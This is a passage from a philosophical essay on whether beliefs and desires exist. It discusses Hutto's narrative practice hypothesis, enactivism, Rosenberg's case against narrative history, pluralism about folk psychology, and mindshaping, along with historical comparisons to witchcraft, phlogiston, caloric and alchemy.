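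Some studies have found that children who hear more stories understand minds better. Juan Adrián and his colleagues reported in 2005 that, among 34 four-year-olds, those whose mothers read to them more often did better on false-belief tasks. In 2010 Raymond Mar, Jennifer Tackett and Chris Moore estimated how many storybooks 55 children aged four to six had encountered, by testing which titles and authors their parents recognised. Children who had encountered more storybooks understood mental states better, even after the researchers allowed for age, vocabulary and family income. They found a similar link for children's films, but not for television. Such studies can't show that the stories caused the difference, since children who are good at understanding characters may ask for more stories.

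Experiments avoid this problem, and they suggest that merely hearing mental words in stories does little. In a 2004 study by Joan Peskin and Janet Astington, kindergarten children from poorer neighbourhoods heard picture books over several weeks. Some heard versions to which the researchers had added words such as "think" and "know". These children later used such words more, but the others became better at explaining false beliefs. Peskin and Astington suggested that children learn more when they have to work out for themselves what a character thinks.

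Talking about stories seems to matter more than just hearing them. In a 2011 study by Veronica Ornaghi, Jens Brockmeier and Ilaria Grazzani, 70 three- and four-year-olds spent two months listening to stories that contained many words for mental states. Half also played games and had conversations that encouraged them to use these words, and they came to understand them better than the children who only listened. This fits Tollefsen's suggestion that children learn mostly from the adult rather than the text. Hutto can accept this suggestion because he always counted conversation as part of the practice, but it makes the stories themselves less important.

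The size of the effect is hard to estimate. Stefan Hofmann and his colleagues combined 45 controlled experiments in 2016 and found that training improved children's understanding of minds by about 0.75 standard deviations, so the average trained child would do better than about 77% of untrained ones. But only some of the experiments used storybooks. Others used methods such as practising false-belief tasks with feedback. In 2018, David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 studies of adults and found that reading fiction improved performance on tests of social understanding by only about 0.15 standard deviations. That result is weak evidence about Hutto's hypothesis, because adults learned to give reasons long ago.

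*Narratives, culture, and folk psychology* (2016) concludes that cultural differences in storytelling correlate with differences in how children come to understand false beliefs, but do not seem to play the key role. New concepts and new words for mental states matter more. This is compatible with Hutto's claim that stories teach children how beliefs and desires combine into reasons, not what a belief is. But most of the studies measured children's understanding of false beliefs or of mental words, so they hardly test his claim.

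### Must a child already understand belief to follow the story?

A child who doesn't realise that Little Red Riding Hood thinks the wolf is her grandmother will miss the point of the bedside scene. The child therefore seems to need the concept of belief before she can learn anything about beliefs from the story.

Hutto accepts this. He assumes that children already have a practical grasp of belief and desire, which he thinks they get from conversation and from mastering sentences such as "She thinks that it's Grandma". Gallagher and Hutto also answer the broader objection that following any story requires a theory of mind, in *Understanding others through primary interaction and narrative practice* (2008). They argue that children's earlier ways of interacting with people, such as following someone's gaze or sharing their interest in a toy, are enough for them to begin following stories.

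This reply avoids the circle, but it makes the hypothesis much less ambitious. As Tollefsen points out, someone who thinks the concepts of belief and desire are innate could agree with Hutto that people learn to tell rich stories about one another. She wonders whether he has changed the subject. The reply also does not challenge eliminativism, because an account of how children learn to combine beliefs with desires assumes that beliefs exist. Hutto's views about what beliefs are come from another part of his work.

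### Minds without content

Hutto developed these views with the philosopher Erik Myin in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017). Enactivists think perception is something animals do in dealing with their surroundings, rather than a process of building a picture inside the head. Hutto and Myin go further and argue that basic minds have no content. These are the minds of animals and infants, and they also include much of adult perception and action. If Anna catches a cup sliding off the table, her eyes and hands respond to the cup, but no state of hers at that moment is true or false. Content appears only when people learn to make claims in a shared language and correct each other's claims.

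Their main argument is what they call the hard problem of content. They assume, as most of their opponents do, that an explanation of content may use only what natural science recognises. Science certainly recognises that one thing can vary with another. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, so a forester can tell the age by counting rings. In 1981 Fred Dretske gave a precise definition of this kind of information. Slightly simplified, a signal r carries the information that s is F if

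P(s is F | r) = 1

where the probability would have been less than 1 without the signal. On this definition no signal can carry false information, because if a tree could have forty rings at the age of thirty-nine, forty rings would not carry the information that it was forty. But a belief can be false, as Anna's is when the knocking turns out to be a loose shutter.

Suppose we relax the definition, so that the rings need only make a certain age probable. If a tree grows an extra ring in a strange summer and a forester miscalculates its age, the forester still makes the only mistake, because the rings never represented the tree's age. Hutto and Myin conclude that one thing does not represent another just by varying with it. If the states of a frog's brain merely vary with the flies around it, they have no content.

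Defenders of content usually also appeal to biological function. Natural selection favoured the frog's visual system because it helped frogs to catch flies, so when a frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system has failed to perform its function. Perhaps to represent something falsely is to fail in this way. Hutto and Myin answer that a heart that stops also fails to perform its function, but it doesn't represent anything falsely. They add that selection does not settle whether the frog's state would mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", since in a pond where these always go together, a frog that responded to any of them would catch the same flies. They accept that the frog's response is directed at flies, but deny that it represents them as anything.

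In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander replies to the worry about frogs and similar animals. Experiments show that a toad will treat a strip of cardboard as prey if it moves lengthwise, as a worm does, but not if it moves sideways. She argues from this that the toad represents the shape and movement, not the food. This considerably narrows what the toad could be representing, but it hardly gives the toad a thought as definite as Anna's.

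The strongest reply to the comparison with hearts comes from Ruth Millikan's work on honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances on the comb, and the angle between its run and the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the nectar. The length of the run indicates the distance. Millikan explains the content of the dance by what the other bees need from it, not by how reliably it varies with the nectar. Natural selection favoured their response because it took them to nectar, and the response can do this in the usual way only if there is nectar at the place that matches the dance. Unlike a heart, then, a dance can be wrong even when the dancer and its followers are working perfectly. If someone has cut down the flowers, for example, the bees fly to an empty field.

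Hutto and Myin can say that the dance guides the bees without telling them anything. But they then need to explain what telling requires beyond guiding, without stipulating that only language can do it. Their argument shows that covariation is not content, and perhaps that bees have no thoughts as precise as a sentence, but it does not rule out that some things in biology can be correct or incorrect.

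### Elimination with a limited scope

If Hutto and Myin are right, animals have no propositional attitudes, because these need content and animals' minds have none. On their view, a dog may run to the door when it hears a key, but it doesn't believe that its owner is there. Likewise, the infants who looked longer when a woman reached into the unexpected box were ready for her to do something else, but didn't think that she would.

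In *Fictionalism about folk psychology*, Hutto argues that our best science of the mind should eliminate the inner representations that cognitive scientists posit to explain how the brain works. But he takes everyday talk of beliefs to be about people, who can make claims and give reasons, so he sees no need for fictionalism. He thinks defenders of folk psychology do better to show that the eliminativists' threats are unjustified. On his view, Fodor's heavy-duty account of belief is false of everyone, but adult speakers still have beliefs, and Anna can still believe that someone is knocking.

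It is less clear where basic responses stop and beliefs start. Suppose Anna hears the knock and walks to the door without saying anything, even to herself. If this was like catching the cup, the neighbour explains her walk by a belief that played no part in it. Hutto could reply that she would give this reason if someone asked her. But people sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. Unless Hutto can say how her walk differed from the catch, beliefs may have to be eliminated from explanations of much of what adults do, as well as of what animals do.

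### Rosenberg's case against stories

Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher at Duke University, also thinks there is no content in the brain, but he concludes that nobody has beliefs. In *How History Gets Things Wrong* (2018), he argues that histories which explain events by people's motives are always mistaken. He doesn't object to historians establishing what happened and when. In *Why most narrative history is wrong* (2018), an extract from the book, he says biographers can get every fact of a life right and still be wrong about why their subject acted.

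One of his examples is Talleyrand, who represented defeated France at the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815. A historian might say that Talleyrand wanted France to be a great power again and thought he could do this by dividing the countries that had beaten it. Rosenberg argues that this explanation could be right only if something in Talleyrand's brain had those contents, and that neuroscientists find only circuits that respond to other circuits. Certain cells in a rat's brain, for example, fire when the rat is in a particular place, and scientists can use them to work out where it is, much as the forester uses tree rings. Rosenberg denies that the cells are about the place, and he says the same of the cells in human brains. *The End of Histories?* (Imaz-Sheinbaum and Roth, 2020) quotes his conclusion that "there were no beliefs and desires anywhere inside Talleyrand's mind".

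Hutto thinks stories teach people to understand reasons, whereas Rosenberg thinks people love stories because they already see one another as having beliefs and desires. He traces this habit to ancestors who survived by keeping track of what others were doing. With the help of language, they turned this ability into a theory about hidden beliefs and desires. Rosenberg thinks the theory was false, even though it helped them hunt and cooperate.

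He also points out that historians never stop disagreeing, whereas successful sciences tend to converge on better explanations. Historians have argued about the fall of Rome since before Gibbon finished writing about it in the 1780s, and there are some 40,000 books on Lincoln. But historians of Rome argue about money, disease and armies as well as motives, so their failure to agree is poor evidence against beliefs in particular. Where they do disagree about someone's motives, the evidence may have disappeared.

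Imaz-Sheinbaum and Roth object that Rosenberg's view leaves him with nothing to explain. Rosenberg suggests that evolutionary game theory could explain why peace lasted after the Congress of Vienna by showing that each country's strategy was the best response to the others' strategies, even if nobody chose it deliberately. But a congress is a meeting that people hold for a purpose, so if there are no purposes, there was no congress, just as there was no real backward motion of the planets for Copernicus to explain. This is a good objection to Rosenberg's examples, though he could accept it and study events that he can describe without mentioning purposes, such as changes in the number of battle deaths.

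Rosenberg also faces a version of Boghossian's objection, that if nothing has content, nothing in his own book is true. The review of *How History Gets Things Wrong* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews treats this as the main flaw in his argument, because he never explains how scientific language can describe anything correctly. Hutto and Myin avoid the problem by allowing that language has content, but they then have to explain how creatures without any content came to have a language. The review sketches an answer in which early humans kept track of one another and acted together, then began to hold one another to social norms, and much later developed norms for using words, including norms of truth. Critics of such accounts suspect that people cannot correct someone's use of a word without already thinking that it is wrong. Defenders can reply that disapproval comes before thoughts of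 that kind, as it seems to in small children, but nobody has yet shown in detail how norms of truth could develop from disapproval.

Hutto can accept Rosenberg's account of the brain and still reject his assumption that a story about Talleyrand is true only if it matches contents in Talleyrand's head. But he then needs another account of what makes the story true, and he faces Davidson's question of which of a person's reasons led them to act. Contemporaries suspected that Talleyrand defended the king of Saxony at the congress because the king had paid him, and not only for the sake of France. Hutto would prefer to ask him, but Talleyrand is dead and was known for lying. Historians look at letters and payments instead, and Rosenberg would say that they learn from these only more about what Talleyrand did. If there is a fact about which motive moved him, Hutto has to explain what kind of fact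 it is, and the narrative practice hypothesis doesn't include an answer.

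## How much of everyday understanding uses beliefs and desires?

In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers argued about how people work out what others believe and want. Most assumed that people do this whenever they understand someone. Pluralists think it is only one method among many. Andrews (2012) developed this idea into a research programme in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, and the programme now has many versions. *Introduction to Folk Psychology* (Andrews, Spaulding and Westra 2020) explains that pluralists think people also rely on character traits, stereotypes, social roles, norms and situations. People use these methods to predict what someone will do, and also to justify, criticise and influence one another.

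Suppose Anna orders soup in a restaurant. She expects the waiter to bring it, and later to bring the bill. In 2007, Heidi Maibom used the example of a waiter to show that people can make such predictions without getting anyone's beliefs right. The waiter may think the soup is disgusting and hope that Anna leaves early, or Anna may be wrong about what he thinks, but she can still predict his actions because she knows what waiters do. She would need to consider his thoughts only if he did something odd, such as sitting down at her table.

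Anna can predict that the waiter will bring soup without thinking about his beliefs. He will bring it only if he believes she ordered it, but he will also bring it only if he doesn't faint on the way from the kitchen, and she needn't have considered that either. If he brings sole instead, though, she will probably say he thought she had ordered sole.

Character traits are a harder case, because mentioning a trait may be shorthand for mentioning beliefs and desires. Suppose a colleague never buys anyone a drink, and Anna explains this by his meanness. Andrews (2008) argues in *It's in your nature* that people sometimes explain behaviour by traits that the person would not accept. The colleague may think he is just careful with money, so his meanness can't be his reason for not buying drinks. Evan Westra replies that traits are dispositions to have certain mental states. A generous person,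 for example, tends to want to help and to think that doing favours is good.

Westra also argues that a trait predicts little unless we know how the person sees the situation. A generous woman won't help someone if she doesn't realise he is in trouble. Harmen Ghijsen answers that we can rely on our own view of the situation. This works as long as both people see it the same way, but it fails when one knows something the other doesn't, as in the story of Maxi.

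Some actions make little sense in terms of beliefs and desires. A woman might tear up a photograph of the man who left her without believing that this will hurt him or do her any good. Celine Boisserie-Lacroix and Marco Inchingolo use this example to argue that we understand her by grasping what her grief and hatred feel like, rather than by finding a belief that would make her action sensible.

People don't always aim at accuracy either. Andrews thinks that a prediction should be accurate, but that an explanation only has to satisfy the curiosity of whoever asked for it. Spaulding adds that people sometimes mainly want to confirm what they already thought or to feel better about themselves. For example, a driver who calls the man overtaking him an idiot is probably not trying to predict what the man will do.

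### How often do people think about one another's minds?

Bryant, Coffey and colleagues (2013), in *Theory of Mind experience sampling in typical adults*, gave 30 adults a handheld device that prompted them about 30 times over ten hours. Each time, they reported whether they were thinking about an action, a mental state or something else. They thought about actions more than about mental states, and they attributed mental states more often when they were not interacting with anyone. If dealing with people required working out what they believed, we would expect the opposite.

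The study was small and could record only thoughts that people noticed, so it doesn't rule out tacit mindreading. Its categories also overlap. Someone who thinks "He's looking for his keys" is thinking about an action, but the thought implies that the man wants his keys and doesn't know where they are. Nautilus magazine reported on another study, in which relationships accounted for only 10% of people's thoughts, compared with 14% for food and 17% for work. That study sorted thoughts by topic, so a thought counted under work could still be about what a boss wants.

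People may also assume that others often act without thinking. Ullman and Bass, in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, give the example of a café employee who asks a customer whether she wants milk. They say that he is following a script, without any belief or desire behind his question, and that the customer doesn't look for a belief or desire. They ran two studies with 4,528 participants in all. In a survey of a representative sample of Americans, people said that a significant share of their dealings with others in the past week had involved someone acting automatically. Other participants watched short videos and quickly agreed about how automatic the behaviour was.

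Ullman and Bass warn that the survey does not show how often others were really acting automatically, and that people probably forget many routine encounters. Their claim about the employee also seems too strong, since he presumably wouldn't ask about milk if he thought the customer had ordered orange juice. But the studies are good evidence that people do not look for a belief behind everything others do.

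People mention beliefs and desires much more when they explain behaviour. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that when people explain a deliberate action, they usually give the person's reasons and seldom mention a character trait. They often leave out verbs such as "think" or "want", and say that Anna took an umbrella "because it was raining". In *Theory of Mind in the Wild*, Wertz and German (2013) report three experiments with preschool children and adults. Seeing someone approach an object led participants to think of mental states about that object, even when the situation also suggested thoughts about something else.

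These findings are compatible with the waiter example. People rarely ask why a waiter brought the soup, because they mostly ask for explanations when something puzzles them. Studies of explanation will therefore make beliefs and desires look more common in everyday understanding than they are.

Cultures may also differ in how much they rely on mental states, as they seem to differ in how children learn about them. In many Pacific societies, people say that it is impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to know what others think or feel. In a 1994 paper cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared American and Chinese explanations of the same murders. The Americans put more weight on the killers' characters and the Chinese on their circumstances. But this difference over traits and situations is little evidence of how often either group thinks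 about beliefs. Jane Lavelle reviewed research on North American, East Asian and South Asian people and concluded that some basic kinds of mental-state attribution may be universal, although everyday practices vary a great deal.

In *Variation and Uniformity in Mental State Talk Across Three Languages*, Smith (2024) recorded English speakers in the United States, Mandarin speakers in China and Arabic speakers in Morocco, and found that the three groups used words for mental states about equally often. He collected speech specifically about other people's minds, so the groups might still differ in how often they raise the subject themselves.

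Counting such words is also a rough way to measure mindreading. In Smith's study, people who used more of them did better on a test of judging mental states from photographs of eyes, but how much people said in total predicted their scores slightly better. In *Mindreading quality versus quantity*, Pomareda, Devine and Apperly (2024) therefore scored 128 psychology students' answers separately for how often they mentioned mental states and how well their explanations fitted the situation.

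This variation does not show that some people lack the idea of belief. Someone who says that nobody can know what another person thinks evidently assumes that other people think.

### How much theory is left?

Westra and Spaulding keep mindreading at the centre of folk psychology and add to it. On Westra's version of theory-theory, someone who hears that a man is a librarian may assume that he is shy. They may then expect him to dread speaking in public, and so predict that he will refuse to give a toast. The stereotype helps them infer what the man believes and wants. If so, folk psychology is a larger theory than Churchland described, but eliminativists can still attack the part about beliefs and desires.

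Andrews does not treat any method as this central, but she still includes beliefs. In her statement of pluralism, she lists propositional attitudes, moods and emotions among the causes of intentional behaviour. If eliminativists are right, propositional attitudes do not exist and her list is mistaken to include them, however seldom people mention them.

How often people ascribe beliefs also depends on what a belief is. If Anna's belief that someone is knocking is only a disposition to speak and act in certain ways, her neighbour ascribes something very like a belief whenever he expects her to behave in those ways. It then becomes hard to distinguish beliefs, traits and habits. Ghijsen thinks pluralists can still distinguish them by saying more exactly which dispositions each word stands for. Even so, pluralists who want to show that people rarely ascribe beliefs do better with a demanding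 view of belief. That is also the view that neuroscience could most easily refute.

### Making people easier to predict

Victoria McGeer suggested in 2007 that people often talk about beliefs more to regulate their own and one another's behaviour than to describe anyone's mind. Mindshaping, a broader version of this idea, means making people easier to understand by teaching them shared norms and holding them to those norms. Zawidzki argued in a 2013 book, and again in *What Is Mindshaping?* (2026), that it explains how humans coordinate so much better than other primates.

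Zawidzki starts with a problem for mindreaders. People's behaviour depends on many beliefs and desires at once, so any one action fits endlessly many combinations of them. The same dog may terrify one visitor but not another because they know different things about it. Anna's neighbour could not consider every set of thoughts that might take her to the door. Zawidzki doubts that a theory or a simulation would solve this problem, because the neighbour would still have to know which of countless possible beliefs to start from.

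Zawidzki answers that most of these possibilities never arise, because people have spent years making one another alike. Children imitate adults so closely that they often copy steps that plainly do nothing. Adults teach them what to notice and what to want. As children grow up, they learn to correct themselves to fit the roles others expect of them. Anna and her neighbour have both learned that a knock usually means a visitor and that one goes to see who it is, so he can ignore nearly everything else she might have thought.

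Talk of beliefs is part of this process. Suppose Anna says she thinks the courier is honest, but counts her spoons whenever he has been in the house. Her friends will ask her to explain herself, and she will have to change either her opinion or her behaviour. McGeer argues that when Anna says what she believes, she gives others the right to criticise her if she doesn't act accordingly. This gives her a reason to become the kind of person she has said she is, and makes her easier to predict.

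If this is right, everyday predictions could succeed even if folk psychology were a poor account of what goes on inside people. We can predict that drivers will stop at a red light without discovering a hidden law about drivers, because other people taught them to stop and will fine them if they don't. Rules that help people coordinate can work well for centuries without changing, which is another reason to discount Churchland's complaint that folk psychology hasn't progressed since Sophocles.

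Zawidzki may dismiss simulation too quickly. If people have made one another alike, each can use their own mind as a model of the others. Mindshaping would then explain why simulation works, and the two accounts would be compatible.

Zawidzki thinks the main challenge to his view is that people seemingly could not shape one another to meet their expectations unless they could already read minds. But a parent who corrects how a child holds a spoon only needs to look at the spoon. If the child says it is raining when it isn't, the parent only needs to hear the sentence and look out of the window. Andrews and colleagues note that Zawidzki also allows for simple, unconscious kinds of mindreading used to predict behaviour. This makes the early stages of mindshaping easier to understand, but it also means that some mindreading came first. According to *Mindshaping in nonhuman great apes*, the hypothesis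 is that only sophisticated reasoning about other people's propositional attitudes came late, after our ancestors had become better at cooperating.

So far, the evidence for mindshaping is mostly indirect. *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping* (Zawidzki and Tison, 2025) collects work on the hypothesis from several fields. In one chapter, *Mindshaping, coordination, and intuitive alignment*, Perez-Zapata, Apperly and colleagues discuss games in which two people have to coordinate without communicating, for example by naming the same city. Different groups make different choices, as one would expect if each group makes its members alike. But people can also adapt when they play with someone from another group, which looks more like mindreading, since they presumably have to consider what someone unlike them would choose. Another chapter, *Mindshaping and strategic learning* (2025), offers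 a basis for designing experiments to identify mindshaping and measure its effects.

### What would people lose if there were no beliefs?

If pluralists are right, people could stop talking about beliefs and desires and still manage much of everyday life. Anna would get her soup, and drivers would stop at red lights. But people would have trouble understanding unusual cases, such as the waiter who sits down at her table, and serious ones, such as the nurse who gives a patient a fatal drug.

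But the fact that people seldom think about beliefs doesn't protect beliefs from elimination. People seldom think about one another's spleens, and a surgeon could still discover that someone doesn't have one. Like simulation theory, pluralism also makes successful prediction weaker evidence that beliefs exist, since Anna can predict what the waiter will do from his role alone.

### Can people turn one another into believers?

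Mindshaping might help defenders of belief in a different way. Davidson thought that believers must meet a norm of consistency, but his argument could not show that anyone does. If people spend years training one another to be consistent, we should expect most of them to roughly meet that norm, and the practice of treating people as believers may have made them believers.

Westfall, in *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds*, develops this suggestion by comparing beliefs with money. Money exists only because of how people think and act, but it is real and affects what they do. He adapts the philosopher Ron Mallon's account of such things. People have a label for a category and shared ideas about what belongs in it, and everyone knows that the others share these ideas. They then treat whatever falls under the label accordingly. Over time, the things in the category come to have more in common,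 so the label becomes useful for explaining what happens.

Westfall thinks belief could have developed in the same way. People share the idea that someone who believes the shop is shut will say so if asked, won't go there, and will change her mind if she sees customers going in. They correct anyone who departs from this pattern without an excuse. As more people conform to it, "She believes the shop is shut" becomes a better explanation of why someone stayed at home.

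He argues that this could happen even if Churchland is right about the brain. Churchland suggested in 1981 that brain activity might be best described in terms of shapes in a space of four or five dimensions. Such shapes are nothing like beliefs, but that doesn't rule this out, since a banknote can be money even though nothing about it resembles money when it is considered only as paper and ink.

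Mallon's account faces a difficulty because it describes shared ideas as beliefs and common knowledge, which eliminativists say do not exist. Westfall replies that a neuroscience good enough to replace folk psychology would have to explain most of what folk psychology now explains, including how people create money and governments, so it might provide a deeper basis for Mallon's account. This is a reasonable hope, but the new science might explain how people create money without mentioning anything that resembles belief.

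Mindshaping can also produce people who only talk like believers. Westra distinguishes ordinary beliefs, which respond to evidence, from symbolic beliefs, which show loyalty to a group. A football fan may insist that his team will win the league, and his friends may call him a traitor if he says otherwise, but he might never bet money on it. Westra thinks that social pressure can make symbolic beliefs a real and important social category, whatever psychologists discover about the states behind them. But the fan has learned mainly what to say, and ordinary belief also requires being ready to act on what one says.

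Westfall also wonders how many other categories people could create in this way, and gives star signs as an example. In the 1970s Hans Eysenck and his colleagues found a slight match between people's personalities and their signs, but later researchers found it mainly among people who knew what their signs were supposed to mean. Astrology seems to have made some of its descriptions slightly more accurate, even though the planets don't shape anyone's character.

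Similarly, years of training could get Anna to speak and act as a believer should. On a light-duty view, that is enough for her to have beliefs. On Fodor's view, her behaviour must also come from inner states with the right content, and others can't ensure this merely by correcting what she says and does. A teacher can get every child in the class to answer seven times eight correctly without knowing which of them remember the answer and which work it out each time.

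## Could belief and desire go the way of witches and alchemy?

People once thought that the sky turned around the Earth and that bad air caused plague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul and Patricia Churchland argue from this record that everyday psychology is probably false too, since minds are much harder to understand than the things common sense has already got wrong. But they list only failures, and Horgan and Woodward (1985) point out in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay* that people have correctly judged for a thousand years that rocks shatter pots and that camels die without water. The failures are more useful as examples of what happens to the things a theory describes when people reject the theory.

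### Witches

The historian Brian Levack estimates that early modern European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Keith Thomas found that a typical English accuser had refused a poor neighbour food or money, heard her mutter as she left, and then fallen ill or lost a cow. Educated judges added that such women had made a pact with the Devil and flew to meetings with him.

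In 1611 the Spanish inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías began checking stories of this kind in the Basque country. According to Gustav Henningsen, who studied his reports, Salazar heard some 1,800 people, most of them children, who had come forward under a promise of pardon. He ordered tests of supposed witches' ointments on animals, which came to no harm. His secretaries went to a meeting place on the night witches were supposed to gather there and saw nobody. Salazar concluded that he had no evidence of a single act of witchcraft.

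No one had harmed others through a pact with the Devil, and educated people eventually stopped believing that anyone had. The accused women, the quarrels and the dead cows were real, and some of the women had cursed their neighbours. Salazar had no better theory of why cows die. Levack stresses that judges often stopped convicting because they distrusted the evidence, even while they still believed in witches. So people can give something up without having a replacement.

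The confessions give Churchland some support, since they show that many people can report things about themselves that never happened. But when Salazar compared the confessions with what his secretaries saw, the two didn't match. Anna's behavior usually does match her report when she says she thinks someone is knocking, because she goes to the door.

### Phlogiston and caloric

In the early eighteenth century, Georg Stahl taught that things burn because they contain phlogiston, which escapes into the air. He thought metals contained it too. On his account, a metal heated in air loses its phlogiston and turns to powder, and heating the powder with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, turns it back into metal. The theory rightly treated burning and rusting as the same kind of process. But the powder weighs more than the metal did. Antoine Lavoisier explained the extra weight by saying that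 the metal takes up a gas, which he called oxygen, from the air. Joseph Priestley had already made the gas and called it dephlogisticated air.

Chemists dropped phlogiston but kept Stahl's grouping of burning with rusting, the recipe with charcoal, and Priestley's gas, renamed oxygen. They also lost some explanations. Horgan and Woodward note that earlier theories had included proposed explanations of why metals are shiny, and that critics complained when Lavoisier's did not. The complaint turned out to be a poor reason to reject his chemistry. Churchland expects folk psychology to explain sleep and how someone catches a ball, which may be just as unreasonable.

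Phlogiston is a less clear-cut case of elimination than it looks. When iron rusts, electrons pass from the metal to the oxygen, so the metal does lose something, as phlogiston chemists believed. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang argues that chemists abandoned phlogiston too soon. They could perhaps have kept the word "phlogiston" as a name for electrons, but ash and water also contain electrons and don't burn.

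Lavoisier's own chemistry included a doubtful substance called caloric, a weightless fluid that was supposed to flow from hot things to cold ones. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon kept producing heat for as long as his horses turned the machine, although a piece of metal should hold only a limited amount of fluid. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. Physicists gave up the fluid, but they still said that fires are hot. They also kept their thermometers, their measurements of how much heat different materials absorb, and a result about the efficiency of engines that Sadi Carnot had derived in 1824 by assuming that caloric exists.

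### Alchemy and atoms

Churchland's main comparison is with alchemy. In his admittedly simplified account, alchemists explained the properties of matter by four spirits: mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. The spirit of mercury, for example, made metals shine and melt. Alchemists hoped to turn cheaper materials into gold by learning to nurture the right spirits in them.

The historians William Newman and Lawrence Principe have shown that this was only part of what alchemists did. Until the late seventeenth century, "alchemy" and "chemistry" meant much the same work, which included distilling, testing ores and making acids and medicines. Early in that century, Daniel Sennert dissolved silver in acid, passed the clear liquid through paper and then recovered the silver. Newman argues that experiments like this helped persuade people that matter consists of tiny, lasting particles.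 Chemists kept many of the alchemists' substances and techniques but gave up the spirits and the hope of making gold in a furnace.

Atoms had a different fate from phlogiston. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable," and in 1808 John Dalton described atoms as indivisible and said that all atoms of one element weigh the same. Both claims are false. J. J. Thomson discovered in 1897 that atoms contain electrons, and chemists later found that atoms of the same element can differ in weight. Nobody concluded that atoms don't exist. Around 1910, Jean Perrin showed that about a dozen ways of calculating the number of atoms in a given amount of matter gave nearly the same result, though they relied on phenomena as different as the jiggling of grains in water and the blue of the sky.

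### What decided whether the entities survived?

In these cases people gave something up when it didn't do what they had supposed and they had no other way of finding it. The witches' ointment harmed no one. Nobody could detect phlogiston except by assuming that burning releases it. Heat and gold survived because people could recognise them without any theory, and atoms survived because so many methods gave consistent results about them. A better theory made it easier to give up phlogiston and caloric, but Salazar didn't need one to give up witches.

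Belief does fairly well by this test. Anna's neighbour can learn what she believes from what she says, what she does, what she would bet on and what surprises her, and these usually agree. For example, if she says someone is knocking, she also goes to the door, and is surprised to find only a loose shutter. The agreement is less impressive than Perrin's, because the neighbour interprets her words partly by assuming that they fit her actions. But he can drop that assumption, and sometimes he decides that she is lying.

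Neuroscience does not yet offer a replacement for belief that would help a court tell murder from an accident. The case for eliminating belief also depends on how words refer, since on a causal-historical theory "belief" could name a real state of the brain however wrong people were about it.

### The alchemist's defence

Churchland imagines that alchemy lasted a little longer, with a clever defender. Chemists have found no spirits in metals, so the alchemist says that being "ensouled by mercury" has always been a functional state, defined by what it does rather than by containing a spirit. Anything that reflects light, melts when heated and combines with other matter in the same state is ensouled by mercury, whatever it is made of. Chemists cannot refute him, because they study only the materials in which such states occur. He can even claim to make gold, since he knows several ways to produce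 something that looks and behaves roughly like it.

Some philosophers defend belief by saying that it is whatever plays a certain role, so it doesn't matter what neuroscientists find. Churchland thinks that someone could have defended phlogiston and the four humours in the same way.

But a functional theory can be false of a thing. *In defence of folk psychology* (Jackson and Pettit, 1990) gives the example of the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs because it does not satisfy the theory. The paper argues that if folk psychology is purely a theory of roles, there is unusually strong evidence that people do satisfy it.

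The alchemist's claim can fail in this way too. If being ensouled by mercury means only that something shines and melts, then copper and lead are ensouled by mercury, and the phrase is just another name for metals. If it also means that the right treatment with mercury and sulphur will turn lead into gold, anyone can try it and test the result with nitric acid, which goldsmiths already knew dissolves most imitations of gold but not gold itself. So the defence saves only the roles that something fills, whereas Churchland suggests it would save any theory.

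Churchland has a better point when he says that a role may be filled and still be superficial. He accepts that the right account of the mind may be functional, but he expects it to resemble folk psychology about as closely as chemistry resembles alchemy. He may be right, but showing that belief explains little does not show that there are no beliefs. Physicists now explain why metals shine by how their electrons move, and they still accept that metals exist.

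The strength of Jackson and Pettit's evidence also depends on their account of the roles. We can observe that Anna's perceptions lead to sensible actions. But if the role of belief also requires particular steps between the knock and her walk to the door, her behaviour is much weaker evidence that something in her fills that role.

### What would refute belief?

On Fodor's demanding view, beliefs must be inner states that have content and cause behaviour. To explain how such states work, he also hypothesises that the brain stores them as sentences in its own code. If scientists found that the brain uses something more like maps, Fodor's code would turn out not to exist, just as caloric did, but there would still be beliefs even on his own view. If they found that nothing with content causes what people do, his view would imply that there are no beliefs.

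In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich proposed a different requirement for beliefs to exist. He thought everyday talk assumes that the same state makes Anna say that someone is knocking and sends her to the door. If speech and action regularly came from separate systems, he argued, neither system would contain beliefs.

Stich cited experiments in which what people said did not seem to match what they did. In a 1970 study by Michael Storms and Richard Nisbett, people with insomnia took a sugar pill at bedtime. Those told it would make them restless fell asleep sooner than usual, presumably because they blamed the pill for their restlessness, but afterwards they denied having thought about the pill at all. But the result is doubtful, because Richard Kellogg and Robert Baron found the opposite effect when they repeated the study in 1975.

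Horgan and Woodward think that Churchland and Stich demand too close a match between folk psychology and the sciences. They also reject Dennett's less demanding view of belief, because they think beliefs really cause behaviour. But each belief could be some event in the brain, as Davidson held, even if neuroscience has no category that corresponds to belief.

Horgan and Woodward separate the principles of folk psychology from the claim that people have beliefs and desires, somewhat as Carnap did with theories in general. The principles would be true even if nobody believed or wanted anything, though they would then apply to no one. Only the claim that people have such states is at risk. Horgan and Woodward say it would be false if a radical version of B. F. Skinner's behaviourism were right, so that past rewards and punishments explained behaviour without any states like belief. They see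 no good reason to expect this, and most psychologists since the 1960s have agreed.

Jackson and Pettit's view would be false if nothing in people connected what they perceive and want with what they do in roughly the way folk psychology describes. Dennett's Martian-controlled puppets would be an example. George Graham and Terence Horgan think even less is needed for folk psychology to be true. They call it "austere", meaning that it says very little about what goes on inside people, and conclude that eliminativism could be true but is very unlikely to be, so presumably only something as strange as the puppets would change their minds.

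### What do ordinary people think belief requires?

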